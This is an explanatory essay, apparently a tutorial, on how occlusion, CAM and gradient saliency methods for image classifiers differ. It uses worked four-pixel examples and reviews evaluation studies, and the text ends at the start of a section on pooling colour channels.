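# Comparing saliency maps from occlusion, CAM and gradient methods

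## What occlusion, CAM and gradient methods compute

A saliency map is an array of numbers, usually shown as a heatmap, that records how much each part of an input mattered to one output of a model. The input is usually a photograph, and the model is usually an image classifier, a neural network that returns a score for every class on a fixed list ("goldfish", "tennis ball"). People use the maps to find out why a classifier gave a particular answer. For example, in *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) ran a standard network on a picture of several sheep. The network reported a cow as well as sheep, and their saliency map traced the "cow" to the one black sheep.

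Most saliency methods belong to three families. Occlusion methods hide parts of the image and record how the output changes. Class activation mapping (CAM) methods add up the internal grids of responses in one network layer, weighted by their importance for a class. Gradient methods use the derivative of the output with respect to each input value. The resulting maps show different kinds of quantity, although they look much alike, with warm colours over the areas marked as important. Deciding which of two maps is better therefore requires knowing what each one measures.

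### Scores, probabilities and feature maps

A classifier first computes one number per class, the class score or logit, which can take any value. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores $S_c$ into probabilities:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_j \exp S_j}$$

The probabilities add up to one, so the probability of "dog" can rise merely because the score of "cat" has fallen. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, gave this reason for using scores to generate images typical of a class, and they computed their saliency maps from the score too. Other methods use the probability. Below, $f(x)$ is whichever output the map explains, and $x_i$ is one value of the input.

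Most of these networks consist largely of convolutional layers. Each layer slides a set of small learned filters over its input. The responses of one filter form a grid, the feature map, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs, and the feature maps of a layer are its channels. In the network that Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained, the first layer turned an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 96 feature maps of 55 by 55. By the end of the convolutional part, 256 maps of only 6 by 6 remained. (A colour image has channels as well: red, green and blue.)

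### Occlusion methods

The basic occlusion method requires no mathematics beyond a subtraction. Run the image through the model and note the output. Cover a small square with a replacement value such as grey, black or the mean colour (the literature often calls this the baseline), run the image again, and subtract. Then slide the square along and repeat until it has visited the whole image. For a window $R$ and a replacement value $r$ the result is

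$$M_R = f(x) - f(x_{R \to r})$$

where $x_{R \to r}$ is the image with every pixel of $R$ set to $r$. A positive value means that the output fell when the region went missing. A negative value means that it rose, so the region had counted against the class.

Zeiler and Fergus's original version of occlusion left out the subtraction. They moved a grey square over the image and plotted the probability of the correct class at each position, so low values mark the important places. In a photograph of a pomeranian and a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped when the square covered the dog's face, and the network's top answer became "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible. Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, divide the drop by the area of the window and average the results where windows overlap. For a square 16 pixels wide, their value is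 1/256 of the plain drop, although both measures have the same name.

Occlusion runs the model once for each window position. Hiding one pixel at a time in a 224 by 224 image takes 50,176 runs, so occlusion methods tend to use larger windows or hide many places at once.

RISE takes the second course. Petsiuk and colleagues draw small random grids of zeros and ones, enlarge them to image size with soft edges, shift each by a random number of pixels, and multiply the image by the result. They then run the model on thousands of such half-hidden images. The value of pixel $i$ is the average output over the masks $m$ that leave it visible:

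$$S_i = \mathbb{E}\,[\,f(x \odot m) \mid m_i = 1\,]$$

*Explaining by Removing* (2020), which treats many explanation methods as ways of removing features, reaches the same interpretation, with the proviso that "visible" is a simplification because the enlarged masks contain values between 0 and 1. RISE doesn't subtract anything, so a pixel with no influence gets the average output, not zero.

LIME, described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), divides the image into superpixels (patches of adjoining, similar pixels), greys out random subsets of them, and fits a linear function that predicts the classifier's class probability from the patches that remain. The fit gives more weight to samples closer to the original image, and a cap on the number of patches keeps the explanation short; the paper's image examples use ten. Each patch's coefficient is its value on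 the map. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), a study of LIME on document images, lists segmentation, which determines the regions that can receive a score, as the first of the method's three steps.

Sliding windows, RISE and LIME are model-agnostic. They need only the model's inputs and outputs, so they would work on a classifier behind a web service.

### Gradient methods

Gradient methods leave the image whole. The derivative $\partial f / \partial x_i$ is the rate at which the output changes when $x_i$ moves by a tiny amount, and one backward pass through the network yields the derivatives for all input values together. Simonyan and colleagues start from a linear model, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where the size of $w_i$ is a natural measure of the importance of pixel $i$. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it, and the gradient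 supplies that function's weights. Their map drops the sign and, for colour images, keeps the largest of a pixel's three values:

$$M_i = \max_{c} \left| \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{i,c}} \right|$$

A high value marks a pixel where a small change would move the output a lot.

Gradient times input multiplies the derivative at each pixel by the pixel's value, $x_i \cdot \partial f / \partial x_i$. This changes the units from output per unit of brightness to output alone. The result usually keeps its sign.

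Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, pointed to a weakness of any derivative taken at a single point. Their example is the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1 the output climbs from 0 to 1, and after that it stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, and gradient times input is zero with it, even though setting $x$ back to 0 would wipe out the whole output. Integrated gradients, their remedy, averages the derivative along the straight line from a reference image $x'$, commonly black, to the actual image:

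$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. Multiplying the average, 1/2, by the distance, 2, gives the full change of 1. In general, the values add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. Programs approximate the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 gradient evaluations. With a black reference image and a single evaluation at $x$, the formula reduces to gradient times input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these formulas, describes this link.

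### CAM methods

The original CAM worked only on networks in which the spatial average of each final feature map feeds straight into the class scores. The weight between a channel and a class then serves as the importance of that channel. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, took the importance from gradients instead, which opened the method to convolutional networks in general. The steps are:

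1. Run the image forward and take the class score $y^c$, before the softmax.
2. Compute the derivative of $y^c$ with respect to every position $(i,j)$ of every feature map $A^k$ in a chosen layer, normally the last convolutional one.
3. Average the derivatives over the $Z$ positions of each feature map, which gives one weight per channel: $\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \partial y^c / \partial A^k_{ij}$.
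4. Add up the feature maps with these weights and set negative sums to zero: $L = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\big)$.
5. Enlarge the small grid to the size of the image.

Selvaraju and colleagues clip negative values in step 4 because they want evidence for the class. They argue that negative positions probably belong to other classes, and they found that the maps located objects less well without the clipping. For the VGG network, the grid has 14 by 14 cells, so a 224 by 224 image gets 196 values, each spread over a patch 16 pixels wide. The derivatives go back only as far as the chosen layer, so the map describes the network from that layer to the output.

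The opening figure of the Grad-CAM paper shows Grad-CAM maps next to occlusion maps of the same cat and dog. Red marks evidence for the class in the Grad-CAM maps, but blue marks it in the occlusion maps.

### What each method delivers

The formulas determine most of what a comparison has to account for. In the table, "native resolution" is the number of separate scores a method computes before the map is enlarged, and "basic element" is the smallest unit that gets its own score.

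| Method | Unit of the values | Possible signs | Basic element | Native resolution | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding-window occlusion | change in output | positive and negative | image window | one value per window position | inputs and outputs |
| RISE | average output with the pixel visible | zero or positive when the output is a probability | cell of a random mask | roughly the grid of the small masks, smoothed by the shifts | inputs and outputs |
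| LIME | fitted change in output per patch | positive and negative | superpixel | number of superpixels | inputs and outputs |
| Gradient magnitude | change in output per unit of brightness | zero or positive | one colour value of a pixel | every pixel | gradients at the input |
| Gradient times input | output | positive and negative | one colour value of a pixel | every pixel | gradients at the input |
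| Integrated gradients | output, adding up to the difference from the reference image | positive and negative | one colour value of a pixel | every pixel | gradients at 20 to 300 inputs |
| Grad-CAM | activation times average gradient | zero or positive | feature-map channel and position | grid of the chosen layer, such as 14 by 14 | activations and gradients of that layer |

Grad-CAM values are nominally in units of the class score, because they multiply activations by the change in score per unit of activation. However, a value of 3 does not necessarily mean that the score would drop by 3 if the region were removed, because step 3 averages the derivatives, giving every position in a channel the same weight regardless of its own derivative, and step 4 discards part of the sum.

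### Four pixels

A network small enough to work out by hand makes the differences exact. Take a grey image of four pixels in a row with brightness $x = (4, 1, 0.25, 0)$, where 0 is black. The network multiplies the pixels by the weights $w = (0.5, 1, -2, 3)$. It sums the products for pixels 1 and 2 into one cell of a feature map and those for pixels 3 and 4 into another, and then adds the cells:

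$$f = (2 + 1) + (-0.5 + 0) = 3 - 0.5 = 2.5$$

The gradient of this function is $w$, so the gradient-magnitude map is $(0.5, 1, 2, 3)$. Gradient times input gives $(2, 1, -0.5, 0)$. One-pixel occlusion with black gives the same values, because setting $x_i$ to zero removes $w_i x_i$ from the sum. Integrated gradients from a black image also gives these values, because the gradient is constant along the path.

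With a window of two pixels, hiding the left pair lowers the output from 2.5 to −0.5, a drop of 3. Hiding the right pair raises it to 3, a drop of −0.5. Each pixel takes the drop for its window, so the occlusion map is $(3, 3, -0.5, -0.5)$. For Grad-CAM, the feature map has one channel with the cells 3 and −0.5. The derivative of the output with respect to each cell is 1, so the channel's weight, which is the average derivative, is also 1, and the weighted map equals the feature map. Clipping turns −0.5 into 0, and copying each cell to its two pixels gives $(3, 3, 0, 0)$.

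For the same row of pixels, RISE scores each pixel by the average output when that pixel is visible. If the masks keep each pixel independently half of the time, pixel 1 scores 2 plus half of the remaining 0.5, or 2.25. The other pixels' scores are calculated the same way.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Weight | 0.5 | 1 | −2 | 3 |
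| Gradient magnitude | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Gradient times input; integrated gradients; one-pixel occlusion | 2 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Two-pixel occlusion | 3 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| RISE, half the pixels kept | 2.25 | 1.75 | 1 | 1.25 |

Gradient magnitude ranks the pixels 4, 3, 2, 1, while contribution size ranks them 1, 2, 3, 4, even though every value in the table is correct. Pixel 4 is black and adds nothing to the score, but increasing its brightness by one unit would add 3. Pixel 1 supplies most of the score, but the score changes little when its brightness changes. RISE gives pixel 4 a value of 1.25, half the full output, although that pixel contributes nothing.

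The variants of occlusion give different maps here too. Dividing by the window's area, as Li and colleagues do, turns the two-pixel map into $(1.5, 1.5, -0.25, -0.25)$. Plotting the output itself, as Zeiler and Fergus do, gives $(-0.5, -0.5, 3, 3)$, so a reader who expects high values to mean importance would pick the wrong half of the image.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, explain the reversal with an investment example. Suppose capital in ten years equals 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. The gradient is useful for deciding where to put the next dollar, and it favours the second investment by almost ten to one. But if someone has already put 100,000 dollars in the first and 1,000 in the second, the first contributes 105,000 dollars to the final capital and the second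 only 10,000. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a local attribution and the contribution a global one, though both concern a single input. They consider contributions the more desirable explanation in most cases. That seems right when the question is why the model gave a particular answer, but the gradient is the better guide to how a small change in the input would alter that answer.

The three methods tie in the table because the network is linear. Ancona and colleagues proved that gradient times input, integrated gradients and one-feature occlusion with zero coincide on linear models. On other models they can differ, though all three remain in units of output. Sarpong and Commey use the product $f = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1), where the output is 1. Integrated gradients assigns one half to each input from the baseline (0, 0), but assigns the full output to $x_2$ from the baseline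 (1, 0), because only $x_2$ changes along that path. Gradient times input and one-feature occlusion with zero both assign 1 to each input, for a total of twice the output, because setting either input to zero makes the whole product zero.

The same difference appears in real images. On a handwritten zero, Ancona and colleagues found high integrated-gradients values in the empty middle of the digit, where one-pixel occlusion showed little. They suggest that the background pixels there matter together, although no single one matters much. Someone judging the heatmaps by appearance might think one of the methods is wrong.

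### Family names are loose

Authors group these methods differently, and Grad-CAM's classification varies most often. Li and colleagues recognise only two groups, backpropagation and perturbation, and put Grad-CAM in the first with the plain gradient. *Saliency Maps*, a textbook chapter, lists both as "gradient-only" methods. Schneider (2026) also counts Grad-CAM as gradient-based in *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History*. Selvaraju and colleagues present it as a generalisation of CAM. Each label has a basis, since Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight feature maps.

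In the four-pixel example, Grad-CAM's map is closer to occlusion than to the gradient, even though Grad-CAM is labelled a gradient method. Its map, $(3, 3, 0, 0)$, looks nothing like the gradient magnitude, $(0.5, 1, 2, 3)$, and is the two-pixel occlusion map with the negative values set to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues noted a similar likeness in their cat-and-dog photograph, where Grad-CAM marked nearly the same regions as occlusion with a small fraction of the computation. One toy network and one photograph prove little about networks in general.

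Score-CAM also fits more than one category. It enlarges each feature map to image size, uses it to mask the input, and derives that feature map's weight from the model's score for the masked image. *Score-CAM* (2019), the paper that introduced it, presents the method as a bridge between perturbation and CAM. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of CAM methods, groups it under "gradient-free and perturbation-based" with Ablation-CAM, which deletes one feature map at a time and measures the change in the score. Schneider describes Score-CAM as selective occlusion. Li and colleagues call perturbation methods truly "black-box", but Score-CAM needs the network's feature maps, so the perturbation label can mislead readers about the access it requires.

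*Saliency Maps* groups LIME with the methods that manipulate parts of the image, and also with integrated gradients, because LIME and integrated gradients both measure against a reference image.

One workable rule is to group methods by what their maps add up. A map that is a weighted sum of feature maps is a CAM map, wherever the weights come from. This rule groups Grad-CAM, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM together and puts RISE and LIME with the occlusion methods. Anyone who reports an average per family still has to list the members, because moving Grad-CAM alone from one family to another can change the averages of both.

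## Checking that the maps explain the same thing

In the four-pixel example, two correct maps ranked the pixels in opposite orders, so maps can disagree without either being wrong. Sarpong and Commey suggest a routine to follow before reporting a disagreement. It first checks that both methods explain the same output number and score the same kind of unit, such as pixels or superpixels. It then compares what each method treats as a missing feature and estimates how much of the difference between the maps comes from sampling and numerical error. Maps from occlusion, CAM and gradient methods need two further checks, on what each method measures about the output and which part of the network it covers, because the methods differ in both. All these checks come before any rescaling, which can make two maps look alike even when they mean different things.

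### Sensitivity, contribution and removal

Gradient magnitude measures the output's sensitivity to a small change in a pixel, integrated gradients measures the pixel's contribution to the output, and occlusion measures the effect of removing the pixel. In the four-pixel network, the contribution and the removal effect are equal because the network is linear. All three differ for the product $f = x_1 x_2$. At the point (2, 1), the output is 2, and the sensitivities are 1 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$. Integrated gradients from (0, 0) assigns a contribution of 1 to each input. Each input has a removal effect of 2, because setting either one to zero reduces the output to zero.

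Sundararajan and colleagues use "sensitivity" as the name of an axiom, which differs from the word's ordinary meaning. The axiom requires that if an image and its reference image differ in one feature and the model's outputs for them differ, that feature must get a nonzero value. The plain gradient is the most direct measure of sensitivity in the ordinary sense, but it fails the axiom wherever the output has flattened out, as in their ReLU example.

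Grad-CAM comes closest to a contribution, although the averaging and clipping keep it from fitting any of the three neatly.

Ancona and colleagues group contribution and removal together as "global" attributions, but their experiment on the handwritten zero distinguishes them. They deleted pixels one at a time in the order each map ranked them, and recorded the output. Deleting in the order of the one-pixel occlusion map changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the order from integrated gradients had the larger effect. This fits their explanation of the two maps, which is that the background pixels matter as a group.

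They also proved that the conflict is general. A map is exact for groups of size $n$ if, for every group of $n$ pixels, its values add up to the change in output when all $n$ are set to zero. One-pixel occlusion is exact for $n = 1$, and integrated gradients from a black image is exact when $n$ is the total number of pixels. Neither is exact for every $n$ unless the model behaves linearly, because one number per pixel cannot represent interactions between pixels.

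*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves a similar limit for sensitivity and contribution. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the space of images into regions and apply one linear function in each. The paper requires a sensitivity map to depend only on that function, so the map stays the same throughout a region. The values in a contribution map must add up to the output, which varies from image to image within the region. No single map can therefore meet both requirements. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) concludes that the two kinds of map need separate comparisons.

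Deleting pixels and measuring the change in the output tests the effect of removing them. Gradient magnitude tends to score poorly on this test, but a low score isn't evidence that the map measures sensitivity badly. Anyone who includes a gradient method in such a test should at least multiply the gradient by the input first.

### Logit or probability

The next check is whether the maps explain the same output, since some methods explain the probability and others the logit. The output can differ even between implementations of the same method. Selvaraju and colleagues defined Grad-CAM on the logit, but Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, report finding Grad-CAM software that uses the probability. A comparison run on default settings can easily mix the two.

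Lerma and Lucas work out how they are related. Differentiating the softmax and rearranging gives

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x} = P_c\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} - \sum_i P_i \frac{\partial S_i}{\partial x}\right)$$

The expression in brackets is the slope of the class's logit minus the probability-weighted average of the slopes of all the logits. A pixel that raises every logit equally therefore doesn't change the class's probability, even if it raises the class's logit a lot.

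We can see this in the four-pixel network by treating its output as the logit of class A and adding a class B with the weights $(0.5, 0, -2, 3)$. Only pixel 2 distinguishes the classes. A's logit is 2.5 and B's is 1.5, so A has a probability of 0.73. Replacing each pixel with black in turn gives the removal effects below.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for class A | 0.5 | 1 | −2 | 3 |
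| Weight for class B | 0.5 | 0 | −2 | 3 |
| Drop in A's logit | 2 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Drop in A's probability | 0 | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |
| Drop in A's logit minus B's | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Pixel 1 supplies most of A's logit and does nothing for A's probability, because it supports B just as strongly.

A worse problem with logits is that their maps can change even when the predictions don't. Suppose the network adds $8x_3$ to both logits. Every probability stays the same for every possible image, but pixel 3 now contributes 1.5 to A's logit instead of −0.5, so it has changed from evidence against A to evidence for it. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) makes the general point that adding the same arbitrary function to all the logits can change their gradients arbitrarily without changing the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Lerma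 and Lucas add that two training runs could therefore produce networks with the same probabilities and very different logit maps.

Probabilities also have a weakness, because their gradient almost vanishes on the images where the network is most confident. With two classes, the formula above reduces to $P(1-P)$ times the slope of the difference between the logits, and at a probability of 0.999 the factor $P(1-P)$ is about 0.001. Lerma and Lucas therefore prefer logits for Grad-CAM, which takes its gradient at a single image, and probabilities for integrated gradients, which also collects gradients from points along the path where the network is less confident.

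Whether a saliency map is more accurate when it explains a probability or a logit can depend on the method. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to give a chosen wrong answer whenever a trigger pattern appeared in the image, so they knew which pixels were responsible. They computed maps for the wrong answer, replaced the highest-ranked pixels with those of the clean image, and counted how often the classifier still gave the wrong answer. They also measured how much of the trigger each map highlighted. CAM methods tended to do better when explaining probabilities, while integrated gradients and related methods did better with logits. Results for plain gradient methods fluctuated, though these methods located the trigger better with logits.

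I would not treat either recommendation as settled, and the two papers differ in what they can show.

Lerma and Lucas argue from the formula and a few example maps. Yang and colleagues measured many maps, but on networks in which one planted pattern controls the answer. They also found that the gap between logits and probabilities narrowed on datasets with more classes. They attribute this to the softmax, but their datasets (CIFAR-10, German traffic signs, and ImageNet) also differ in image size and subject.

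For their final ranking, Yang and colleagues used the output that had suited each family, which was probabilities for CAM and logits for the rest. They call this set-up consistent. It shows each family at its best, but the ranking then compares maps that explain different outputs. A comparison meant to isolate the effect of the method should use the same output throughout. Running it once with logits and once with probabilities shows whether the ranking depends on the output.

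### One class or a contrast between classes

The third option, shown in the last row of the table above, is to explain the difference between two logits. This removes the ambiguity because anything added equally to both logits cancels out. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) applies this to HiResCAM, a CAM method that multiplies each activation by its own derivative instead of the channel's average derivative. The resulting maps show why the model scores one class higher than another specified class. A binary classifier with a single logit doesn't need this correction because its logit already represents the difference between the two classes.

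Ordinary Grad-CAM can also produce contrastive explanations. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) feeds it gradients for the question "Why P, rather than Q?" without changing how it weights feature maps. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) reports a simpler method, which is to backpropagate from the probability instead of the logit. This works because the gradient of a softmax probability already subtracts the other classes' gradients. Someone who switches from logits to probabilities therefore also switches from explaining one class to explaining a contrast, perhaps without noticing.

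*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) sorts the questions that saliency maps are used to answer along two axes. The reference frame is either pointwise (why this answer?) or contrastive (why this answer and not that one?). The granularity is either a single class or a group of classes.

| | Single class | Group of classes |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | Why husky? | Why dog? |
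| Contrastive | Why husky and not shih-tzu? | Why dog and not cat? |

Fur texture may distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu but be useless for telling a dog from a cat. A map that highlights the fur would then be a good explanation of the first distinction and a poor explanation of the second.

Elisha and colleagues adapted the methods to each kind of question. For contrastive questions, for instance, they used a contrastive version of Grad-CAM. They used the second-highest class within the same group as the competitor, and scored the maps by blacking out pixels and tracking probabilities. Because the group scores were higher, they conclude that explaining groups is easier than explaining single classes. That inference is shaky because each kind of question has its own scoring formula, so it is safer to compare methods within one kind.

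### How much of the network the map covers

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, argued that Grad-CAM has a much easier task than input gradients, because it usually explains only the layers after the last convolutional one, and introduced same-layer comparison to remove the advantage. They divide the network into two parts:

$$f(x) = f_{\text{explain}}\big(f_{\text{pre}}(x)\big)$$

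The first part of the network, $f_{\text{pre}}$, counts as preprocessing, and every method explains the rest, $f_{\text{explain}}$, in terms of the activations that $f_{\text{pre}}$ outputs. For Grad-CAM in its usual form, $f_{\text{pre}}$ contains all the convolutional layers. For input gradients, it passes the image through unchanged. Any method can be applied at another layer. Gradient times input then multiplies that layer's activations by their derivatives, and occlusion blanks out squares of the feature maps instead of the image.

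The four-pixel network can be split after the feature map, whose cells are 3 and −0.5. At that layer, gradient times input gives $(3, -0.5)$ and Grad-CAM gives $(3, 0)$. These maps differ only because Grad-CAM clips the negative value to zero. At the pixels, gradient times input gave a different map, $(2, 1, -0.5, 0)$.

To score the maps, Rao and colleagues used an existing test built on image grids. They picked ImageNet photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence, and joined four of different classes into a two-by-two grid. A map for one class should fall inside that class's photograph. With $A^+(p)$ for the positive value at pixel $p$, the score for photograph $i$ is

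$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{\text{all } p} A^+(p)}$$

A perfect map scores 1 and a uniform one scores 1/4. In a smaller version, the left and right halves of the four-pixel row serve as two images, so a uniform map scores 0.5. Gradient times input puts all its positive value on the left and scores 1. RISE scores 4/6.25, or 0.64, because it gives a positive value even to a pixel without influence. Gradient magnitude scores 1.5/6.5, or 0.23, because it measures sensitivity.

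Rao and colleagues ran eleven methods on two networks, VGG11 and ResNet18, with 2,000 maps per method in each setting. They applied every method at three depths: the input, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer. At the input, the gradient methods scored poorly, and their positive values were almost as likely to fall outside the right photograph as inside it. At the last layer, integrated gradients and gradient times input localised about as well as Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM localised very poorly when applied at early layers.

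Part of the agreement at the last layer follows from algebra. In ResNet18, only a spatial average and one linear layer come after that point, so the derivative is the same at every position in a channel and Grad-CAM's averaging changes nothing. Before clipping, gradient times input summed over channels equals Grad-CAM, and so does integrated gradients from an all-zero feature map. Clipping doesn't affect the grid score, which ignores negative values. The more informative finding is how far the same methods' scores fell when they were used to explain the whole network.

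In a longer study, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) found the same trends in deeper networks, including VGG19 and ResNet152. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that the layer strongly affected results for every method and measure it considered, but that the best layer depended on the measure. Scores from deleting pixels peaked at layer 14 for almost all methods, while robustness to small input changes was best in later layers. Comparing methods at the same depth therefore still requires choosing that depth, and a result at one layer may not hold at another.

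### Maps that mark what the network cannot use

If two of the photographs in the grid show different breeds of dog, the network may use one dog as evidence for the other's class. The grid score would then penalize a map that correctly marks both.

In a test called DiFull, Rao and colleagues arrange four photographs in a grid, pass each through the convolutional layers separately and give each its own classification head. The other three photographs cannot influence that head's score, so any value a map assigns to them is certainly an error. Blacking them out would not give the same guarantee, since a network can still react to the shape and position of a black patch. The test also puts the same class in the top-left and bottom-right corners, to catch methods that highlight both photographs when only one could have affected the score.

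Gradient methods did almost perfectly on DiFull at every depth, because the derivative of the score with respect to a disconnected photograph is exactly zero. Occlusion also did well. Grad-CAM marked both copies of the repeated class, since it applies its averaged weight to the whole feature map, including parts with no connection to the score. RISE produced noisy maps for about half of the images. DiFull detects definite errors, but it doesn't test whether a map picks out the right pixels within the photograph. Input-level gradient maps passed it, yet the same kind of map did little better than chance on the ordinary grids.

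Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2025), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, studied Grad-CAM's error in theory and in a trained network. Their theorem concerns a small network with one convolutional layer, a pooling step and a linear layer. They set the linear layer's weights for the lower half of the image to zero and draw all the other weights at random, with variance $\tau^2$. If there are $V$ filters and $V$ is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value at position $(i,j)$ satisfies

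$$\mathbb{E}[L_{ij}] \ge \frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\,\lVert m \rVert_2$$

Here $m$ is the patch of the image that the filters are applied to at that position, and $h \times w$ and $h' \times w'$ are the sizes of the feature map before and after pooling. The bound is positive wherever the patch isn't black, including in the half that the network doesn't use. This is largely because clipping sets negative values of the sum over channels to zero. With random weights, the sum is zero on average before clipping, so its average afterward is positive. The theorem covers only an untrained network, so the experiment is stronger evidence.

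The researchers trained a version of VGG16 on ImageNet with the connections from the bottom nine rows of its last feature map fixed at zero. This hides a strip 54 pixels high, or 24% of the image. The network still ranked the right class first for 66.5% of images, compared with 71.5% without the mask. They showed it images with one object in the visible part and another of the same class in the hidden strip. Some were pairs of photographs, and a generative model made the others.

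The measure is the square root of the sum of squared values inside the strip, divided by the same quantity for the whole map, so it is not the share of the map's total that falls in the strip. A perfectly even map would score 49%, and the correct score is zero. Grad-CAM scored 22.7% on the photographs and 21.6% on the generated images. Of the eight CAM methods, only HiResCAM scored zero. Score-CAM scored 19.9% and Ablation-CAM 21.0% on the photographs. Neither takes its weights from gradients, so the likely cause of their nonzero scores is that both, like Grad-CAM, use a single weight per channel.

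The four-pixel network reproduces the error if we raise pixel 4 from 0 to 1, which makes the right cell 2.5, and cut that cell's connection to the output. The derivatives are then 1 for the left cell and 0 for the right, which average 0.5. Grad-CAM multiplies both cells by this average and gives $(1.5, 1.25)$, so the right half looks nearly as important as the left. HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own derivative and gives $(3, 0)$.

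### Who can run which method

The methods that can be compared depend on access to the network. Someone who can only query it through a web service is limited to model-agnostic methods. Gradient methods require the network's weights and software that can differentiate it. CAM methods also need feature maps laid out as a grid. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) makes the same basic division between gradient-related and model-agnostic methods. Lerma and Lucas use "model-agnostic" in another sense, for maps that depend only on the function a network computes, not on how it computes it. Integrated gradients is model-agnostic in that sense, although it needs gradients.

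*One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) describes Grad-CAM as applicable to any differentiable network, but Ancona and colleagues left it out of their study because it was designed for convolutional networks. Transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, need an adapted version. Elisha and colleagues tested five methods on convolutional networks and five on transformers, with only one method in both sets. Readers can use their results to rank methods within an architecture, but not to separate the effect of the architecture from that of the methods.

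Model-agnostic methods work with any network, but they take more computation. Rao and colleagues slid a 16-pixel square across a 448 by 448 image in steps of 8 pixels, which takes 55 × 55, or 3,025, runs of the network for one map, plus one for the intact image. Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and a partial backward pass. Ancona and colleagues mention a perturbation method that can take hours per image. Yang and colleagues excluded perturbation methods from their benchmark partly because of the computation required, so their ranking doesn't include occlusion.

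These methods still depend on the user's choices. The size and spacing of the masks and the replacement value all affect the map, and the replacement value can also bias the scoring. RISE gives credit to pixels that happen to share a mask with important ones. Sarpong and Commey also describe how a developer can deceive LIME by training a model that discriminates on real data but not on the altered inputs that LIME generates. LIME's explanations then don't show the discrimination. Outside auditors, who have no access to the weights, are the most vulnerable to this.

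Comparing the methods at the same layer also changes how much access to the model occlusion needs. Blanking out part of a feature map requires running the layers after it separately, which a web service doesn't allow. Occlusion at a hidden layer is therefore as model-specific as Grad-CAM. Someone without access to the model's internals can only use occlusion at the input, where Grad-CAM does worst.

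### Equal depth and usefulness

Most people who use saliency maps never choose a layer. Their software computes Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer and integrated gradients at the pixels. One could object that Rao and colleagues compare versions of the methods that few people will ever see, and that the gap at the usual layers is the one that matters. They partly acknowledge this in the 2023 study, where they note that explaining more of the network may make localisation worse, and that the balance between the two probably affects how useful a map is.

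Comparing the methods at their usual layers is right when choosing which map to show a user. If a radiologist needs to know roughly where a classifier found its evidence, the performance of integrated gradients at the last layer matters only if someone is willing to provide the map from that layer. But this comparison doesn't support conclusions about the methods themselves. A reader who learns that Grad-CAM beat integrated gradients might infer that averaging gradients works better than integrating them, when applying both at the same layer removes most of the difference. Good localisation at the usual layer also doesn't guarantee that the network used what the map marks, as the masked VGG16 shows.

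Both comparisons are worth running. The native track scores each map as its method normally produces it, and the matched track scores the maps again after equalising depth, scale and resolution. Depth and resolution are hard to separate because a map from the last layer is also coarser. Rao and colleagues found that smoothing alone greatly improved the localisation of some input-level maps, so part of the apparent effect of depth may come from resolution.

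## Putting the values on a common scale

Maps that explain the same output at the same depth can have very different ranges. In the four-pixel example, values run from −0.5 to 2 for gradient times input, from 0.5 to 3 for gradient magnitude and from 1 to 2.25 for RISE. Most software rescales maps before drawing or scoring them. A full pipeline pools the colour channels, deals with negative values, caps outliers and then rescales, and papers often call the whole sequence "normalisation". Each step discards information that a later score may depend on.

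### Pooling the colour channels

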